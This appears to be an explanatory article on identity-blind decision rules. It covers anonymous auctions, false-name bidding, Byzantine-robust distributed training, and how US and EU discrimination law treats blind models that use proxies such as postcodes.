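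Mass, Fugger and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Perfection*, propose a restriction that a regulator could check by reading the payment rule. Whatever the bids, each bidder must have been able to get almost the same result as any other bidder by changing their own bid. The first-price auction meets this condition, since a loser could have won at almost the winner's price by bidding slightly more. The second-price auction doesn't, because if one bidder bids a huge amount and everyone else bids zero, the winner pays nothing, but any other bidder would have had to pay that huge amount to win.

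Under this restriction, two bidders with the same value and the same distribution of possible values can expect the same benefit in every equilibrium. For bidders with different distributions, the gap in expected benefit is limited by how different the distributions are. But when bidders differ, an auction under this restriction can't maximize revenue or always give the item to the person who values it most. The winner's payment can depend only on the winner's own bid, so two people with the same value bid differently if they expect different competition.

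In *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions*, Chen and Knyazev (2025) find that the most profitable auction whose outcomes do not discriminate is a second-price auction in which the losing bids determine the reserve price for the highest bidder. When the bidders differ in advance, this auction earns strictly more than one with any fixed reserve.

For example, suppose Ann values an item at 1 or 4 and Ben values it at 2 or 3, with each value equally likely. If the losing bid is 1, it must be Ann's, so the seller can set a reserve of 2, which Ben is willing to pay. If the losing bid is 2 or 3, it must be Ben's, so the seller can set a reserve of 4, which Ann is willing to pay. These reserves earn 3 on average, compared with 2.25 for the best fixed reserve. Honest bidding is still best because each bidder's price depends only on the other's bid, and anyone with the same value and the same rival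 bid would get the same result.

### What a common price costs

The simplest way to ignore identity is to offer the item to everyone at one price, p, and sell to anyone willing to pay it. If Fᵢ(p) is the probability that buyer i's value is below p, the expected revenue is

p × (1 − F₁(p) × F₂(p) × … × Fₙ(p))

In Deb and Pai's example, a price of 2 always sells the item to buyer 1, which earns 92% of the optimal auction's revenue.

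Alaei, Hartline and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing*, proved that the optimal auction earns at most e ≈ 2.72 times as much as the best common price, however many buyers there are and however much they differ. They compared the common price with an idealised seller who can set a different price for each buyer and may sell more than one item, as long as the average number sold is at most one. This seller earns at least as much as any real auction, so the true ratio could be smaller. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing*, compared the common price with the optimal auction directly and found that the exact worst-case ratio is 2.62, so the best common price always earns at least 38% of the optimum.

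Both results assume that the buyers' values are independent and that each distribution is "regular", which means that the curve of revenue from one buyer against the probability of selling to them never bends upwards. Common distributions such as the uniform, normal and exponential are regular. Without regularity, the ratio can be as large as the number of buyers.

To see why, suppose three buyers usually value an item at 0. The first has a 1 in 100 chance of valuing it at 100, the second a 1 in 10,000 chance of valuing it at 10,000, and the third a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of valuing it at 1,000,000. If the seller sets a separate price for each buyer, it earns about 1 from each on average, or almost 3 in total. A single price for all three earns at most about 1, because a price low enough for the first buyer earns little from the other two, and a higher price loses the first buyer.

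A second-price auction with a common reserve earns at least as much as a common price, because competition can push the price up. The auction's worst-case ratio is exactly 2 for two bidders, but for any number of bidders, Jin and colleagues showed only that it lies between 2.15 and 2.62. In *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing: Beyond Linear Utility*, Feng, Hartline and Li (2019) extended the approach to buyers with limited budgets and some risk-averse buyers, and found that the common price still earns at least a constant fraction of the optimum.

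All these ratios describe worst cases in which buyers' values come from different distributions. *Optimal Pricing For MHR and λ-Regular Distributions* (2018) proves that if the values come from the same distribution, then under natural assumptions the revenue from a common price approaches the optimum as the number of buyers grows.

### Auction networks for bidders who are alike

Nobody knows a general formula for the optimal auction of several items, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it. The network takes every bid as input and computes who gets each item and what each bidder pays. Training rewards revenue and penalises regret, which is the most a bidder could have gained by bidding dishonestly.

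When all bidders' values come from the same distribution, some optimal auction is equivariant, so a symmetric architecture does not exclude the best solution. *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design* (Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) found that an ordinary network called RegretNet does not learn this symmetry reliably. With four bidders and five items, renumbering the bidders and items typically changed its revenue by 3.8% to 15% of the estimated optimum, even after training on 500,000 examples. Two people with identical bids could receive different results. With six bidders and ten items, bidders who coordinated their positions in the list could cut the seller's revenue by more than 8%.

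Rahme and colleagues removed this sensitivity by construction, using a network of weight-sharing layers like those in *Deep Sets*. Trained on only 20 examples, their network did well on new bids, while RegretNet did not. It also worked with numbers of items not seen in training, but not with new numbers of bidders. With enough data, both networks came close to the optimal revenue.

Qin, He and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms*, proved that averaging any auction over all orders of the bidders keeps its expected revenue the same and never increases its expected regret. Revenue stays the same because every order is equally likely when the bidders are statistically alike. Regret cannot rise because a bidder must choose one dishonest bid for all the orders, which cannot gain more on average than choosing the best dishonest bid for each order.

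The table shows their results for a single item worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder. Each cell gives revenue, then regret in hundred-thousandths:

| Bidders | Optimal auction | RegretNet | Averaged after training | Averaged during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.417, 0 | 0.415, 17.4 | 0.415, 16.3 | 0.420, 14.6 |
| 3 | 0.531, 0 | 0.535, 18.3 | 0.535, 13.3 | 0.541, 16.4 |
| 5 | 0.672, 0 | 0.658, 15.9 | 0.658, 6.5 | 0.677, 13.2 |

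Averaging after training changed only the regret, as the theorem predicts, and more than halved it for five bidders. Averaging during training also raised revenue. Some networks earned slightly more than the optimum, which is possible because honest bidding was not quite the bidders' best choice. Qin and colleagues report no error bars, so the small differences in revenue may partly reflect chance. The theorem also applies only when bidders are alike. When they differ, averaging can lower revenue because it removes any useful distinction between them.

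### One participant under several names

If one person submits two bids under different names, a symmetric rule receives the same list of bids as if two people had submitted them, so it treats both cases the same way. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) studies this kind of fraud in auctions where people can bid on combinations of items. One such auction, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids and charges each winner the amount by which their presence reduces what the others get. Honest bidding is always best in a VCG auction when nobody can use false names, but the paper shows that a bidder who can use them can sometimes do better by cheating.

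*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a small example. A rival bids 5 for items A and B together and nothing for either one alone. Another bidder values each item at 4. If this bidder bids 8 for the pair, they win and pay 5, the value the rival loses. If they instead bid 4 for A under one name and 4 for B under another, each name pays only 1. Without the first name, the rival would win and get a value of 5. With it, the second name wins B and gets 4, so the first name pays the difference, and the same calculation applies to the second name. The total payment falls from 5 to 2.

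If both false bids were 5, the bidder would pay nothing. Someone who valued the items at only 1 each could then win both against a rival who valued the pair at 5.

The example works because the rival wants both items or neither. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder gains nothing by using false names in a VCG auction if an extra item is worth less to the other bidders, taken together, the more items they already have.

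Another defence is to sell all the items as one bundle. Splitting a bid across false names then gains nothing, but the auction cannot give A to one person and B to another. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo et al., 2000) presents a less restrictive auction in which honest bidding is each participant's best strategy, even when people can use false names. In simulations it produced more total value than always selling one bundle, but it does not guarantee the most valuable allocation.

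Abandoning symmetry would not solve the problem by itself, because names provide little information if anyone can create a new one. Iwasaki, Katsuragi and Yokoo, in *False-name bidding in first-price combinatorial auctions with incomplete information*, call it virtually impossible to identify every participant in an internet auction. False names can also protect people from discrimination. For example, Tzamos and Wilkens point out that if a search engine tried to charge small advertisers more, they could avoid this by copying their accounts.

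### Persistent attackers in distributed training

In distributed training, many computers, called workers, train one model together. In each round, every worker uses its own data to calculate how the model's weights should change, and a coordinator combines these reports. Some workers may be faulty or malicious, so coordinators often use a rule that resists extreme reports, such as the median, instead of the average. These rules usually don't depend on which worker sent which report.

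In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) found that rules that look for a typical report can fail even when every worker is honest. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. Under several of these rules, the network learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data. A rule can therefore treat every worker alike and still discard information from a minority of the data.

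Malicious workers cause a further problem. Karimireddy and colleagues call a method permutation-invariant if its result stays the same when someone shuffles the reports separately in each round. They prove that for every such method there is a training problem on which the expected error cannot fall below a constant multiple of

δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of honest reports, and μ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best weights. More rounds of training do not remove this error, provided there are enough malicious workers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) notes that the result holds even when all honest workers have the same objective.

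Honest reports vary by chance, so a small distortion is hard to notice in one round. Over many rounds, chance errors cancel out but a consistent distortion adds up. Suppose an honest worker typically misses the right value by 1 in a random direction, and a malicious worker always misses by 1 in the same direction. Over 100 rounds, the honest worker's average error shrinks to about 0.1, while the malicious worker's is still 1.

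The coordinator can see this difference only if it can link each worker's reports over time. In the solution that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, each worker sends a running average of its reports, called momentum:

new average = (1 − β) × new report + β × old average

With β close to 1, the average covers many rounds. They prove that combining these averages with a suitably robust rule makes training converge despite malicious workers, though more slowly as the share of malicious workers grows. In tests on image recognition with 25 workers, momentum generally improved every robust rule they tried.

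This method still treats workers equally in the sense that renumbering them once, and keeping the new numbers throughout, would not change the result. It gives up only the stricter symmetry under which the numbers could change every round, so workers with identical histories still get identical treatment. The labels here only link each worker to its own history, whereas cooperating agents that need different roles may require labels that distinguish them from the start.

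The defence depends on each worker keeping one identity. If different workers could be malicious in each round, the lower limit on the error would apply to every method, even those with a memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, to stop attackers from posing as someone else or as several workers.

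## Does the law treat a blind model as a fair one?

Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union prohibits treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. In many settings it also prohibits applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without good enough reason, which they call disparate impact. A blind model cannot use a recorded attribute, so it avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment. Its results can still differ between groups, so being blind is no defence against a claim of disparate impact.

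### When a proxy counts as unequal treatment

Two banks might refuse loans in the same postcodes, the first because most residents are Black and the second because the houses flood. Their models compute the same function and both pass the flip test, but only the first bank has treated applicants differently because of race. Nobody could tell this from the architecture alone, because it depends on why the managers chose those postcodes.

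The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the US federal agency that regulates consumer finance, prohibits lenders from designing or applying even neutral criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic in order to help or harm people who have it.

Requiring proof of intent leaves a gap for machine learning. A blind model may learn to infer sex from a CV because doing so reduces its training error, even if none of its developers intended it. Some commenters on the CFPB's rule argued that disparate-impact claims are especially important for automated credit models, where intent is hard to establish. The CFPB replied that lenders remain liable for proxies and pretexts, and that disparate-impact liability could discourage the use of AI to expand credit.

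### The American test for unequal effects

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote a standard for such claims into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

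The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of this test. They are easier to follow with the earlier example of a blind model that shortlists everyone with at least three years of experience, and so selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

1. A rejected woman must show that a particular practice, here the three-year rule, causes the difference.
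2. The employer must then show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the woman can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller difference, such as a short work test.

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The women's rate is two thirds of the men's, which is below that threshold. Leaving sex out of the model's inputs does not resolve any of the three steps.

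### Federal policy since April 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. Its stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), it directs all agencies to give such enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however, so its effect differs from one area to another:

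| Area | What federal agencies have done | What the law still provides |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Since July 21, 2026, the CFPB's rule has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unequal effects | The Supreme Court has not decided the question |
| Housing | In January 2026, the housing department (HUD) proposed to remove its regulations on discriminatory effects | A 2015 Supreme Court decision allows disparate-impact claims |
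| Employment | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) decided to stop investigating disparate-impact claims | Title VII still contains the 1991 test, and workers can sue |
| Federally funded programmes | In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations | The statute prohibits intentional discrimination |

The CFPB based its lending rule on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims where a law refers to the consequences of an action, as the housing law does with the words "otherwise make unavailable", and the CFPB found no such words in the lending law. The previous regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*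 that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the lending law, though the CFPB points out that neither analysed the law's text. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will adopt the new reading.

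In housing, HUD (2026) proposed to leave the interpretation of disparate-impact liability to the courts. In late April, when the rule was still a proposal, Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that it would remove the agency's own test for these claims. The law firm Nixon Peabody advised in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) that housing providers would still need to examine the effects of their policies, because the claims rest on court precedent.

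For employment, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It did not declare the 1991 test invalid, but read it so narrowly that only practices likely to conceal intentional discrimination would violate it. Under this reading, the three-year rule would be presumed job-related, and the employer would need only a reasonable business purpose. The rejected woman would have to prove that the work test was just as effective, including in cost, and she would lose if its effectiveness was reasonably debatable. The guidelines are much more demanding. They call for a validation study of a selection procedure that has a disparate impact, and list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation for such a study.

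The difference matters for blind models because most of those with sensible inputs would pass the narrow test. But the opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In a letter to the EEOC's chair, Representative Bobby Scott (2026) stressed that Congress explicitly prohibited disparate impact in 1991. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

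### How California defines a proxy

State laws can impose liability that federal agencies no longer pursue. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, Executive Order 14281 directs the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides such laws. That instruction does not itself override them.

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 1, 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected basis. The definition does not require the correlation to be intended and sets no numerical threshold for it. It is broader than Datta and colleagues' technical definition of proxy use, which also requires the feature to influence the decision.

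The California rules prohibit automated systems and selection criteria, including proxies, that discriminate on a protected basis. Using a proxy does not by itself break the rules, and the employer may raise the usual defences. Evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to both the claim and the defence. An employer that left out the protected attribute and never checked the results could therefore be in a weaker position than one that measured them.

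Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

European law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on a protected ground. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An employer can usually defend direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, so it matters whether using a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination.

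Direct discrimination does not require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination on the ground of sex, since only women can be refused for that reason. A blind model that rejected applicants because they were pregnant would also discriminate directly, even though sex was not one of its inputs.

Most proxies are less exact. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters at normal height in most districts. In a mostly Roma district, it had placed them about six metres above the ground, where customers could not read them. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, and could otherwise still be indirect discrimination. The same two tests could apply to a blind model that used a postcode.

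The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) complain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that regulators have not defined how developers should do this. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

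Such an examination may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process these data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a, kept the condition of strict necessity, and extended the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, such as employers. An organisation may use the sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and it must restrict access to them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

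Article 4a permits this processing but does not require it. An audit that uses only sex or age data does not need the article's permission, because neither is a special category under the GDPR. A company can record applicants' sex under the ordinary rules for personal data if it has a lawful reason.

### Measuring outcomes without the attribute

A company that never records applicants' sex cannot directly compare its selection rates for women and men. It also cannot easily measure how strongly other features act as proxies for sex, because training a classifier to predict sex from those features requires data on people whose sex is known.

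The alternative is to estimate each person's group. Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, describe a method that predicts race from surname and location, and note that its reliability is disputed. Errors in such estimates can hide a difference. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size, and an auditor identifies people's groups correctly 80% of the time. If the mistakes are equally common in both groups and unrelated to approval, the auditor will find an approval rate of

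0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

for the first group and 44% for the second. The measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20. The auditor could correct it by dividing by 0.6, but would first need to know the true groups of enough people to learn how often the method is wrong. If the mistakes are related to approval, this correction does not work.

American lenders face this problem because federal rules generally forbid them to ask applicants for non-mortgage credit about their race or sex. Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their compliance. It declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the bureau has no authority over other laws on disparate impact.

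Employers may also soon no longer be required to report their workforce demographics. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes a vote to propose ending this requirement. The reports count existing employees, so they cannot show whether a hiring model rejected more women than men, but they can reveal a disparity that deserves investigation.

A company can avoid part of the conflict by keeping the attribute in a separate file that is accessible to auditors but not to the model. The model remains blind, and the company can still calculate selection rates. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest this kind of restricted access.

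In the United States, the harder question may be what the company can do with the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, a company could replace the three-year rule because a work test predicts performance better, but not to bring its selection rates for racial groups closer together. Networks that recognise group membership in order to equalise outcomes would be especially hard to defend.

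### Should blindness be the legal standard?

The case for blindness begins with the principle that nobody should make decisions about people by group. In 1987, Justice Antonin Scalia described Title VII as meant to create "a color-blind and gender-blind workplace". T. Elliot Gaiser and Joshua Craddock, who signed the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, argue that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so employers liable for every such effect would have to adjust their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. They add that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes.

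Blindness is also a clearer rule, because an employer can check which fields a model receives far more easily than it can validate a hiring test. Industry groups that supported the CFPB's rule wanted similar clarity, and the agency worried that uncertainty about effects deters lenders from trying new policies. Blindness also protects privacy when a company never collects the sensitive data, since it then cannot leak or misuse it. Privacy is also the reason for the GDPR's limits on such data.

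Ruf and Detyniecki, researchers at the insurer AXA, accept that collecting sensitive data carries a privacy risk but argue, without measuring either risk, that ignoring group membership is more dangerous. They imagine a system that proposes starting salaries based on past pay, in a company that used to underpay women. Even if the data didn't record sex, the system could reproduce the pay gap through proxies such as the age at which someone started university, which can hint at sex in a country where only men do military service.

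Ceccon and colleagues provide some experimental support. They trained models on data with deliberately introduced biases and tested them on data without those biases. They found that proxies combined with biased outcome records could be far more harmful than having too few examples from a disadvantaged group. Removing the protected attribute addresses neither the proxies nor the biased records.

When the EEOC changed its enforcement policy, Kalpana Kotagal, the agency's only Democratic appointee, warned that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Morrissette (2026) defends the workforce reports on the principle that what isn't measured can be denied, which is also the paper's title.

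Both sides recognise that an employer often cannot know whether a practice has a disparate impact until it studies the results by group. For Ruf and Detyniecki, this is the reason to collect data on the protected attribute, but Gaiser and Craddock oppose requiring such studies because the studies bring race into decisions that would otherwise ignore it. Keeping the attribute in a separate file addresses much of the privacy objection, but not the concern that an employer who sees a gap will feel pressure to close it by favouring one group.
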